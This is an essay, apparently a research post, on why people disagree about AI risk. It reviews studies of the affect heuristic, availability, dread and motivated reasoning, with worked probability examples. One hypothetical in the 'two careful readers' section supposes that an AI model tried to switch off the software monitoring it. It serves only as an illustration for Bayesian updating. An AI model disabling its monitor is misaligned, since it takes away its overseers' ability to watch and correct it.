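The prediction that failed was that people who read that a technology brings little benefit would come to see it as riskier. In 2000, it had held for only one of the three technologies. Efendic and colleagues suggest that facts about benefits may stir weaker feelings than facts about risks, or that people know useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. If people judge AI as they judge nuclear power and preservatives, hearing about its dangers should make them expect less good from it, and hearing about cures it could bring should make them fear it less. But deciding that its benefits are overhyped should not make them fear it more.

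There is strong evidence that changing people's judgement of either risk or benefit changes their judgement of the other. The evidence that feelings cause this change is much weaker, because neither team measured people's feelings about the technologies before and after they read the texts. Finucane and colleagues accepted that people might also be reasoning from one rating to the other. Efendic and colleagues add that people may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". They asked their American participants about their general mood and found the link between the two judgements somewhat stronger among those in a pleasant mood, but few participants were in an unpleasant one.

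An invented example shows why the coupling could matter for AI. Suppose the evidence supports a benefit of 100 if all goes well and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs 500. Going ahead is then worth

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 500 = 40$$

A person with a bad feeling about AI lowers the benefit to 80 and raises the chance of catastrophe to 16%. For that person, going ahead is worth

$$0.84 \times 80 - 0.16 \times 500 = -12.8$$

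A modest feeling can reverse a conclusion because it affects both the estimated benefit and the estimated chance of harm. Either change alone would have left the total above zero, at 22 or at 4. A person with a good feeling, who puts the benefit at 120 and the chance of harm at 5%, gets a total of 89 and may not see why others disagree.

### Perceived risk and benefit in surveys about AI

Surveys about AI often show the same inverse link. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, questioned 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 short scenarios from a list of 71, which ranged from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". People who saw more risk on average also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public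 and −0.30 among the academics. The academics saw less risk and more benefit overall, and gave risk less weight when judging whether a development would be good or bad.

The weaker correlation among academics fits the idea that people rely on feelings most when they know least. But a correlation does not show that feeling drives either judgement. Someone who had read a persuasive book about AI and unemployment would rate the risks high and the benefits low, and might come to dislike AI only as a result. The design could also have produced some of the correlation, because participants received random scenarios, and those who happened to get a grim set would have reported more risk and less benefit whatever they felt about AI.

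Other surveys suggest that a single feeling doesn't fully explain how people judge both benefits and risks. In *LLMs for health*, a 2026 survey about health chatbots, people who had used chatbots and people who trusted institutions saw more benefits, while more educated and more left-leaning people saw more risks. If one feeling produced both ratings, the groups that saw more benefits should mostly have seen fewer risks too.

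In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, about military uses of AI. They asked about AI's risks and benefits separately, since a person may think AI has a great deal of both. Seeing AI as beneficial was the best predictor of support for military uses, but people who saw AI as riskier also tended to be more supportive, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some respondents treat military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, seeing danger in AI can be a reason to go ahead with it, as it partly is for Cowen, who does not want to wait for a "more Chinese" version of the technology.

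The history of the AI safety movement also fits poorly with a simple version of the affect heuristic. Rudolf and Florence, in *Positive visions for AI*, trace the movement to a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed, and hoped for, an "intelligence explosion" and the settlement of the universe. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful can consistently expect both its possible benefits and its possible harms to be enormous. A survey of the general public could easily miss them, because ratings of benefit and harm can have a strong negative correlation overall even if a small group rates both nine out of ten. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) points out that research on AI attitudes nearly always relates variables across a whole sample, which can hide subgroups whose views fit together differently.

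### When feelings crowd out probabilities

Strong feelings might also make people less sensitive to how likely an outcome is. The thought of an electric shock is about as unpleasant at a 1% chance as at a 20% chance, so a person who goes by the feeling will treat the two chances much alike. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that the insensitivity to probability found in gambling experiments is stronger when the outcomes arouse emotion.

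"Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks" (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) describes an experiment in which 40 people were asked to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of receiving the prize, 70% did. Lowering the odds seemed to reduce the appeal of the money more than that of the kiss. In another experiment, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18.

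*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the kiss experiment with 7,218 people in many countries. 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original result (d = −0.08, compared with 0.74 among 40 people in 2001). FORRT records no other replication of the study and codes this one as failed. *Many Labs 2* did not repeat the electric-shock experiment, and preferences about film stars may be a poor guide to how people respond to terror. Even so, the original kiss result is too weak to rely on.

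If the effect had held up, it could have influenced both camps. A person who dreads extinction might find a 1% chance of it as intolerable as a 10% chance, and a person who longs for a cure for ageing might think a 1% chance of finding one as worth pursuing as a 10% chance. Bengio's refusal to accept even a 1% chance of a really bad outcome doesn't need this explanation. Someone who thinks the loss would be vast can reject a 1% chance of it by multiplying the probability by the size of the loss.

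### Dread and unfamiliarity

In studies that began in the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists had people rate dozens of hazards on traits such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. Most of the traits fell into two groups. Hazards that rate high on the first, which Slovic called dread, seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and forced on people. Hazards that rate high on the second, unfamiliarity, are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both, while bicycles scored high on neither. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

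An AI that escapes human control and kills everyone would score close to the maximum on every trait in both lists. This may explain why people worry more about AI than about familiar dangers that they consider equally likely to kill them. The traits explain less about why two people disagree about AI, because the early studies mostly compared the average ratings of different hazards. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that using averages made the traits seem to explain more than they did, and that the traits accounted for only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. He also suspected that people dread a hazard partly because they already think it is risky, in which case dread can't fully explain why they think so.

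People may, however, disagree about which traits AI has. Cowen compares AI with fire and the printing press, which his readers have lived with all their lives, while Alexander compares it with an alien starship. Readers who accept Cowen's comparison should find AI more familiar and controllable than those who accept Alexander's, and research on hazards predicts that they will be calmer. An observer can't easily tell whether the comparison calmed them or appealed to them because they were already calm.

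Familiarity with AI does not consistently predict how risky people think it is. Brauner and colleagues found that the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity than the academics did, and they cite research in which people who knew AI better trusted it more. But they also cite Lee and colleagues, who found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT considered AI riskier. In the health chatbot survey, more educated people also saw more risk. Some kinds of knowledge seem to reassure people and others to alarm them, perhaps because using a chatbot every day affects people differently from reading about how chatbots fail.

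### How easily examples come to mind

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the availability heuristic in 1973. In one study they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people judged most of them to be more common as the first. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people answer by thinking of examples, and that it is much easier to search memory for words that begin with K than for words with K in third place, such as "ask".

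In another study, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and others had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 people who compared the numbers, 80 wrongly said there were more names of the sex with the famous names. The famous names were easier to remember, and people apparently took this as a sign that there were more of them. Tversky and Kahneman thought ease of recall was often a good clue, because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads only when something else, such as fame, affects memory.

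Later research cast doubt on the letter study. Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out in 1998 that most consonants are more common in first position, so the five on the list were exceptions. They tested German speakers on a wider range of letters and found that judgements roughly followed the true frequencies, though the speakers overestimated rare cases and underestimated common ones. Availability did not predict these errors. The result with famous names has stronger support, and Stuart McKelvie replicated it in the 1990s.

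Neither of the 1973 studies could separate how *easily* examples came to mind from how *many* did. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two by asking people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. People who described twelve had more evidence of assertiveness, but they rated themselves as less assertive than people who described six. Six examples are easy to find but twelve are hard, and the people asked for twelve seem to have taken their difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. In a further experiment, people heard music that supposedly helped or hindered their memory. When they could blame the music for their difficulty, the effect disappeared or reversed.

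This effect is better supported than most of the classic biases. Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson pooled 263 studies of this kind in a 2018 meta-analysis and found a medium-sized effect on average, though they estimated that selective publication might account for up to a third of it. The feeling of ease explained a third to a half of the effect.

### Is catastrophe easy or hard to picture?

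Writers on AI have used availability to explain both why people fear it too much and why they fear it too little. Cowen complained that people talk themselves into pessimism about AI. He argued that a person who starts from a blank page finds it harder and harder to see how the parts of a good future would fit together, whereas "boom!" needs no further detail. He thought that people who keep arguing also acquire an illusion of predictability. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books on superintelligence contain such vivid stories that the subject is very easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

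Others think catastrophe is too hard to picture. Yudkowsky suggested that people underrate extinction because nobody has lived through one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that stories of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, have a poor intuition for exponential growth, and find nothing in the stories that connects with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for the most effective message. A message about unemployment might work better than one about extinction because people find unemployment easier to picture, but also because they think it far more likely.

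Both sides could be right about different people, because trying to imagine an outcome can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to imagine. In an experiment published in 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease said to be spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the easy symptoms then thought themselves more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it.

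If thinking about AI works this way, picturing a catastrophe will make people more worried if they have read many detailed scenarios or enjoy inventing them, and less worried if all they can picture is a scene from a film. Both groups could honestly say they had thought hard about it. This prediction comes from an old study about headaches, and someone would need to test it on AI before relying on it.

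The findings of Schwarz and colleagues complicate Cowen's claim further. If people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, having to list more examples should make them less pessimistic. Naming two ways AI might kill everyone is easy, but naming twelve is hard, and people who struggle with the last few might decide that the danger is smaller than they thought. The experiments on dividing up a question suggest the opposite, since each extra disaster on the list should raise the judged probability. Researchers could test the two ideas by asking some people for two routes to catastrophe and others for twelve, then asking everyone how likely a catastrophe is.

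Cowen says that destruction is easier to describe because it is easier to destroy than to create, which suggests a possible reply to his own point. If destruction really is easier, then the ease of describing it is partly evidence of how likely it is, just as common words are easier to recall than rare ones. An engineer who easily lists ways a tall tower could fall is not biased, because there are many more ways for it to fall than to stand. The reply depends on whether AI resembles the tower in this respect. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* made a similar objection, noting that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down even if nobody can predict the long-term effects of nuclear power.

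People may also fail to describe good futures because they are already worried. Rudolf and Florence observe that visions of what AI might do for humanity have shrunk as the technology has come closer. They attribute this trend within AI safety partly to people who think extinction is so likely that they concentrate on preventing it. If so, pessimism would have caused the shortage of hopeful scenarios, at least at first, though the shortage could later make newcomers pessimistic.

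### Headlines about extinction

Some of what comes to mind about AI comes from the news. *The guarded engagement loop* notes that bad news generally affects people more than good news and that negative headlines attract more readers, so AI's risks may stand out even when coverage is neutral on average. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis that found thirty years of *New York Times* articles on AI were more often positive than negative, and a study that found more negative headlines after the launch of ChatGPT.

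Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how such headlines affect readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about harms AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that the sets would differ in content but not tone.

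The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31, but this increase was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. Their main question was whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher.

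The availability heuristic predicts a rise after five headlines, but so do other explanations. A headline can supply information as well as a vivid picture, and an unbiased reader who learns that some experts are worried might revise an estimate in response. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask how easily people could picture a catastrophe. They also realised after the first experiment that their question about capability mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they later added separate questions. To isolate availability, researchers would have to give two groups the same facts, one in a vivid story and the other in a dry summary, and measure how easily each group could imagine the outcome.

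The affect heuristic predicts that if the headlines made people feel worse about AI in general, they would see every kind of risk as larger. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the third experiment, the increase was 0.12 points and not significant after correction, so support for the prediction is slight.

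The results also give some support to the view that catastrophe is hard to picture. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks as clearly less likely than present harms, but about equally significant if they happened. Participants may not have really imagined the end of humanity, or they may have scored job losses so high that the ten-point scale left little room above them. Headlines moved opinion by about a quarter of a point, which is far too little to turn a risk-skeptical person into a risk-concerned one. Years of reading might have a larger effect, but people largely choose their own long-term reading.

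### Precaution and the dangers people notice

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used availability to explain a puzzle about the *precautionary principle*. Strong versions of the principle call for regulation whenever something might do serious harm, even if the evidence is uncertain. Sunstein argued that such a principle, taken literally, rules out every option, because regulating and not regulating can both do serious harm. Strict testing keeps harmful drugs off the market, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who will die without them. Closing nuclear power stations prevents accidents, but it may mean burning more coal.

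People nevertheless think that the precautionary principle tells them what to do. Sunstein thought this was because they notice some dangers and overlook others, and he named availability as one of the main reasons. He also thought that people mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature too much, and neglect probabilities when their emotions are strong. He drew on the electric-shock experiment for the last of these. He noted that Europeans and Americans were cautious about different things, and that Europeans were not more cautious in general, though many believed they were.

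On this account, people in both AI camps could be equally precautionary. Irving would be thinking of human extinction, and Barnett of the patients who would die during a delay. It isn't obvious which danger comes to mind more easily. Films have given most people a picture of machines turning on their makers, but many have also watched a relative die of cancer. But a death that a faster discovery would have prevented is harder to notice, because it looks like any other.

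Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacked a version few of them hold. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed restricting the principle to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, some options could end in disaster, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what a safer option guarantees. In those cases the principle tells people to avoid the option with the worst possible outcome. It does not rule out every option, because the conditions require that a safer one exist. Anyone who applies the principle to AI has to show that these conditions hold. Barnett would deny that the gains matter little, and Cowen would deny that a pause is a safer option.

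Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answered the charge of paralysis by requiring consistency: the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If a plausible but unproven route to disaster is enough to justify a pause, people must also look for equally plausible ways the pause could lead to disaster. They then can't rely only on the dangers that come to mind, which removes much of the bias that worried Sunstein. The requirement may still leave more than one course of action open.

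*Big bang, low bar* defends discussion of existential risk from AI against critics who want to set it aside, including the editors of *Nature*. It mainly argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Sunstein would partly agree, since he accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But this argument applies to many kinds of catastrophe. Someone who fears that a pause would hand a decisive weapon to a dictatorship can make it, as can someone who fears that AI will escape control. People who can't calculate either probability may well give more weight to the catastrophe they find easier to imagine.

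## Motivated reasoning when the evidence is unclear

*Motivated reasoning* means handling evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. A vivid scenario can mislead people who have no preferred conclusion, but many people in the AI debate have one. An engineer whose salary depends on AI may want to believe it is safe, and a campaigner who has predicted disaster for ten years may not want to.

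In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished wanting to be right from wanting a particular answer. Wanting to be right usually makes people more careful. For example, people who expect to defend their judgement to others rely less on first impressions, at least if they know this before they see the evidence. Wanting a particular answer could instead bias people toward that answer.

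Kunda argued that even then, people can't believe whatever they like. They want to feel objective, so they look for reasons that would persuade an outsider, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they find some. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her past successes more readily than her failures. She doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted to believe something else.

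If Kunda is right, the bias should have more influence when the evidence is vague, because readers who dislike a clear result can find little to say against it. Nobody knows how AI will turn out, so readers can find respectable arguments for calm or for alarm, and can stop looking once they have the ones they wanted.

### How much room does vague evidence leave?

Kunda and a colleague asked people to read about a study of caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease worse, and others read that it slowed it. Heavy coffee drinkers were less persuaded by the first version, and people who drank little were less persuaded by the second. The less persuaded readers also listed fewer strengths in the study's methods. They still recognised that some parts were stronger than others, but gave every part less credit.

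Clear evidence can persuade even people who would rather not believe it. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) uses a national survey that was under way when a damaging video came out in the British "Partygate" scandal, over parties in government buildings during the Covid lockdowns. After the video, even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower. Onishi argues that this happened because the misconduct was severe, the evidence was clear and nobody could doubt which party was responsible. This fits Kunda's account, although the survey doesn't show how the same people would have reacted to a less clear-cut scandal.

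Forecasts about AI are often unclear because they come as ranges. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 30% and doesn't say which values are most likely. A reader who thinks the lowest values are likeliest, with likelihood falling steadily up to 30%, ends up with an average of about 11%. A reader who assumes the reverse ends up with about 20%, and both can say they accept the report.

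Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, tested whether people interpret such ranges to suit their own views. The topics were climate change and American gun laws, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In both studies, people's motivations and worldviews affected which values they thought likely. Differences in numerical skill and general reasoning ability did not explain this. The effect shrank when the researchers made the correct reading clear. They did this with a graph, and in one case the effect disappeared, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

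People also read ranges differently when they have no obvious motive. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study in which Americans read that a chemical in drinking water would probably give one person in a million cancer, but that the true figure could be from zero to ten. About half thought the highest number was the correct one. Dieckmann and colleagues showed that some of the disagreement over ranges follows people's worldviews, but they did not show that people's wishes caused it. Someone who already has good reasons to think climate change is serious may sensibly expect the truth to lie near the alarming end.

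### Wishful thinking about shocks and losses

Researchers can separate the effect of wishes from that of earlier beliefs by asking a question on which nobody has earlier beliefs. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, showed people a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and asked whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later, and in others a right tilt did. People's answers had no effect on the shock, and correct answers earned money, so the best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

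People were less accurate when the true answer was the threatening one. Three further experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money:

| Participants | Task | Threat | Loss of accuracy when the truth was threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
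| 407 | Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |

On average, people were right 78% of the time when the truth was harmless and 70% when it was threatening. Since guessing would give 50%, the threat reduced their advantage over guessing by almost a third. In all four experiments, the bias was larger for harder-to-read patterns. With the shocks, the bias was about 2 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest.

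Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to trade comfort against cost. In their model, the amount of wishful thinking is

$$W = \frac{2\sigma q Z}{M + 2\lambda}$$

Here *Z* is how bad the outcome would be, *q* is the chance of it once the threatening pattern has appeared, and σ is how much the person minds waiting for it in fear. *M* is the payment for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which rises as the evidence becomes clearer. Vague evidence should therefore increase the bias, and it did. A worse outcome should also increase the bias, and a larger payment for accuracy should reduce it.

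Those last two predictions mostly failed. People said they were more anxious about losing £5 than £0.10, but their bias grew by only 2.7 points, which was not significant. In the first three experiments, a higher payment for accuracy did not reduce the bias, even when it was 200 times the lower one. People did care about the money, because they took longer over their answers and said they concentrated harder, but they couldn't see any better.

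The dots were different because anyone could count them. Among people who said they sometimes counted, the higher payment reduced wishful thinking. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed almost no wishful thinking, though there were only 36 of them. More than half of the participants never counted, and the higher payment did not reduce their bias. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that higher payment reduces wishful thinking only when people can use the extra effort to get clearer evidence. They suggest that self-deception may have no downside up to a limit that depends on how clear the evidence is.

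Nobody can yet check the answers to the big questions about AI the way one can count dots. If this result carries over to those questions, having a great deal at stake won't by itself make people judge the danger more accurately. Cowen's challenge to offer predictions that an investor could use won't either, except where it leads people to check something they can find out.

The results also suggest that the wish to avoid a loss biases people more than the hope of a gain. In a fifth experiment, 600 people faced the same amounts of money, described to half of them as losses and to the other half as gains. Those facing losses showed a bias of about 14 points, while those hoping for gains showed none and were about 5 points less accurate when the truth was good news. Engelmann and colleagues think some of the people hoping for gains were hedging, because betting against the gain gave them a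 chance of the accuracy payment if the gain didn't come.

There is better evidence that fear of a catastrophe can produce false calm than that hope for new cures can. This seems to count against the risk-skeptical, though a person may also fear dying from a disease that AI could cure, and would then find it comforting to believe that AI will be safe and arrive soon. Some people expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment. Those who described themselves this way showed slightly less wishful thinking, though the link was weak. This habit might contribute to the pessimism of some risk-concerned people.

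People differed considerably in how biased they were, and some consistently leaned the other way. A person's bias in one half of the rounds correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half, so the differences were not just noise. Explaining the two camps requires differences like these, but both halves came from a single session about patterns and small losses. People form judgements about AI over years of reading and argument, which gives them more chances to correct themselves or find excuses.

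### Two careful readers of one report

Outside such experiments, people usually come to the evidence with beliefs already formed, and it becomes hard to tell a wish from a belief. Suppose an AI company reports that one of its models tried to switch off the software monitoring it. Ana and Ben agree that such a report is twice as likely if advanced AI is going to be dangerous as if it isn't. Ana thought beforehand that the chance of danger was 50%, and Ben thought it was 5%. By the rules of probability, each should double the odds:

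$$\text{Ana: } \frac{0.5 \times 2}{0.5 \times 2 + 0.5} = 67\% \qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{0.05 \times 2}{0.05 \times 2 + 0.95} = 9.5\%$$

Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 45 to 57 points. If Ben owns shares in the company, an observer might think he dismissed bad news to protect his money.

They could also disagree because they trust the source differently. Suppose both had started out thinking there was a 30% chance that AI is dangerous. Ana thinks the company would publish such a report 80% of the time if AI were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't, so she moves to 63%. Ben thinks the company likes the publicity and would publish it 80% of the time either way, so he stays at 30%. His distrust might itself come from what he wants to be true, but we can't tell from his reaction to the report, because staying at 30% is correct for someone who distrusts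 the company.

Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s attributed the results of every study of motivated reasoning to earlier beliefs, not wishes. One reply drew on the finding that people who freely agree to argue for something they don't believe often change their minds to match what they said, apparently to avoid feeling foolish. When researchers gave them a tranquilliser first, they didn't change their minds. If people were simply reasoning from what they already believed, the tranquilliser should have made no difference. This is good evidence that feelings can drive a change of mind, though the situation was rather unusual.

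Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand revived the criticism in 2020 and applied it to experiments on politics. Researchers typically show Democrats and Republicans the same information but randomly vary which party it suits. Information that suits a person's party usually also fits what that person already believed. The random assignment therefore changes two things, and either could explain a difference in how people react. In 2025 Andrew Little proved a more general version. If researchers know only a stand-in for someone's motive, such as party membership, but not their beliefs, then a person with different beliefs and no motive could have given the same answers.

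Researchers can avoid the problem by creating the motive themselves. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree a test has to do this, but argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly for politics. In a 2002 study by Erica Dawson and colleagues, people chose which evidence to check to find out whether a claim was true. About half chose the evidence that could disprove the claim when it implied that they might die young, compared with only about 15% otherwise. In 2026 Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski told people, falsely and at random, that their personality matched the character of a certain country, and put them on its "team". Even this weak loyalty produced a small bias in what they believed.

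The economist Michael Thaler used a different method in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). He asked Americans factual questions on political topics such as crime and immigration, and had them give a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that their number was too high, or that it was too low, and had to judge whether its source always told the truth or always lied. Someone who thinks both answers equally likely learns nothing about the source from the message, whatever they believed before. People nevertheless put more trust in messages that favoured their own party. If they gave their true midpoints, this is hard to explain unless their wishes influenced their judgement.

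Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the order in which people learn things to look for motivated reasoning. Someone who updates correctly should end up with the same belief whichever of two facts comes first. But someone who first learns that their own party supports a proposal may then want the next argument to be good. An effect of order would therefore suggest motivated reasoning, though ordinary forgetting could also cause it.

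A simpler precaution is to measure people's earlier beliefs and allow for them. When Celniker and Ditto did this in 2024, people still rated a scientific study's methods lower if they disliked its result. Together, these designs make it likely that wishes bias judgement to some extent, but they don't show that wishes explain most of the disagreement in any real dispute.

### Have the classic findings held up?

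The best-known experiment in the field had the weakness that Tappin and colleagues describe. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Students on each side found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted them, and said afterwards that they held their original view more strongly. Accepting welcome evidence easily and looking for flaws in unwelcome evidence is called *biased assimilation*.

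Some of this could be good reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks that 80% of studies are sound and give the true answer, and that the rest are worthless and give either answer half the time. If he believes there is a 5% chance that a technology is dangerous and reads a study finding that it is, the probability that the study is sound should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 29\%$$

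If the same study had found the technology safe, he should have put the figure at 88%. So even a person with no preference about the answer will trust studies that fit his existing beliefs much more than studies that don't, just as we trust a thermometer less when it reads 60 degrees in winter. But he shouldn't become *more* confident that the technology is safe after reading one study on each side.

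That stronger effect has less support. As Kunda notes, the students in 1979 moved towards the first study they read, whichever side it favoured, until they received a list of criticisms of it. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found biased assimilation again. Their students said their views had grown more extreme, but the researchers did not find this when they compared the students' attitudes before and after. In three large experiments that Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published in 2020, including one on the death penalty, people on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence they had read.

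Another famous result suggested that clever people are worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of results from an invented trial. In one version it concerned a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The 223 stands out, but only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice this. Other participants saw the same figures presented as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. In this version, numerical skill helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most skilled were the most divided. Kahan and colleagues called this *motivated numeracy*.

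If that were true of AI, we should expect technically skilled people to disagree most, because they would use their skill to defend their side. But the finding has not held up well. In a preregistered replication in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues did not find that bias increased with numerical skill. Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no link between the two in a large random sample of Americans in 2023. However, an Australian experiment with 504 people, *I'll See It When I Believe It* (2019), did report motivated numeracy about climate change.

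In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's final beliefs on political questions with those an unbiased reasoner would have reached from the same starting point. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the unbiased result. In a Discover interview, *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan also made the weaker claim that careful thinkers and even expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. The later results don't contradict that. People who are good with numbers can still engage in motivated reasoning, but there's little reason to think they are more prone to it than others.

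Neither side of politics seems much more stubborn than the other. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), psychologists who disagreed about this designed the tests together. Of 44 ways to measure rigidity, they could agree on only one, which was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, participants rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence and rated the claims again. For example, some people saw the claim that the economy does better under Democratic presidents, while others saw a matching claim that favored Republicans.

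Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by an average of 20 points and conservatives by 18. In the second, the averages were 15 and 13. People with more extreme politics moved only very slightly less than others. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people with firm views ignore whatever they dislike. But they don't rule out motivated reasoning, because someone can move in the right direction and still not move far enough. Participants also saw evidence for only one side of each claim.

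Facts can weaken belief even in conspiracy theories, which people often regard as the extreme case of motivated reasoning because believers are supposed to want to believe them. Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that a conversation with an AI that answered a believer's own arguments with facts reduced belief by about a fifth on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this worked only because people see an AI as impartial. The researchers told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, and the label made no detectable difference.

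Everyone in this second study had their belief challenged, so unlike the earlier study, it can't show how much confidence would have dropped after a chat about something else. Most participants also still leaned towards their theory at the end. Even so, the results suggest that many people hold such beliefs partly because nobody has ever answered their particular arguments. The results don't show that facts could settle the dispute about AI in the same way, because the AI that challenged these beliefs could draw on a large body of established facts about, say, the moon landings, and no such body exists for machines that haven't been built yet.

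### The motives each camp sees in the other

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, thought he saw wishful thinking about AI in 1950. He listed objections to the idea that machines could think, and called one "heads in the sand." It held that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should "hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing didn't think this needed refuting and suggested consolation instead. He expected it to appeal most to intellectuals, because they value the power of thought more than other people do.

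People who worry about AI today more often point to money and careers. They like to quote the novelist Upton Sinclair, who said it was difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depended on his not understanding it. Yoshua Bengio has described a related motive in himself. He encountered the arguments about catastrophic risk years before he took them seriously, and has said he looked away partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. His admission is more persuasive than an accusation, since he had nothing to gain from it in the argument. But he said this after changing his mind, and people aren't always reliable about why they once believed something.

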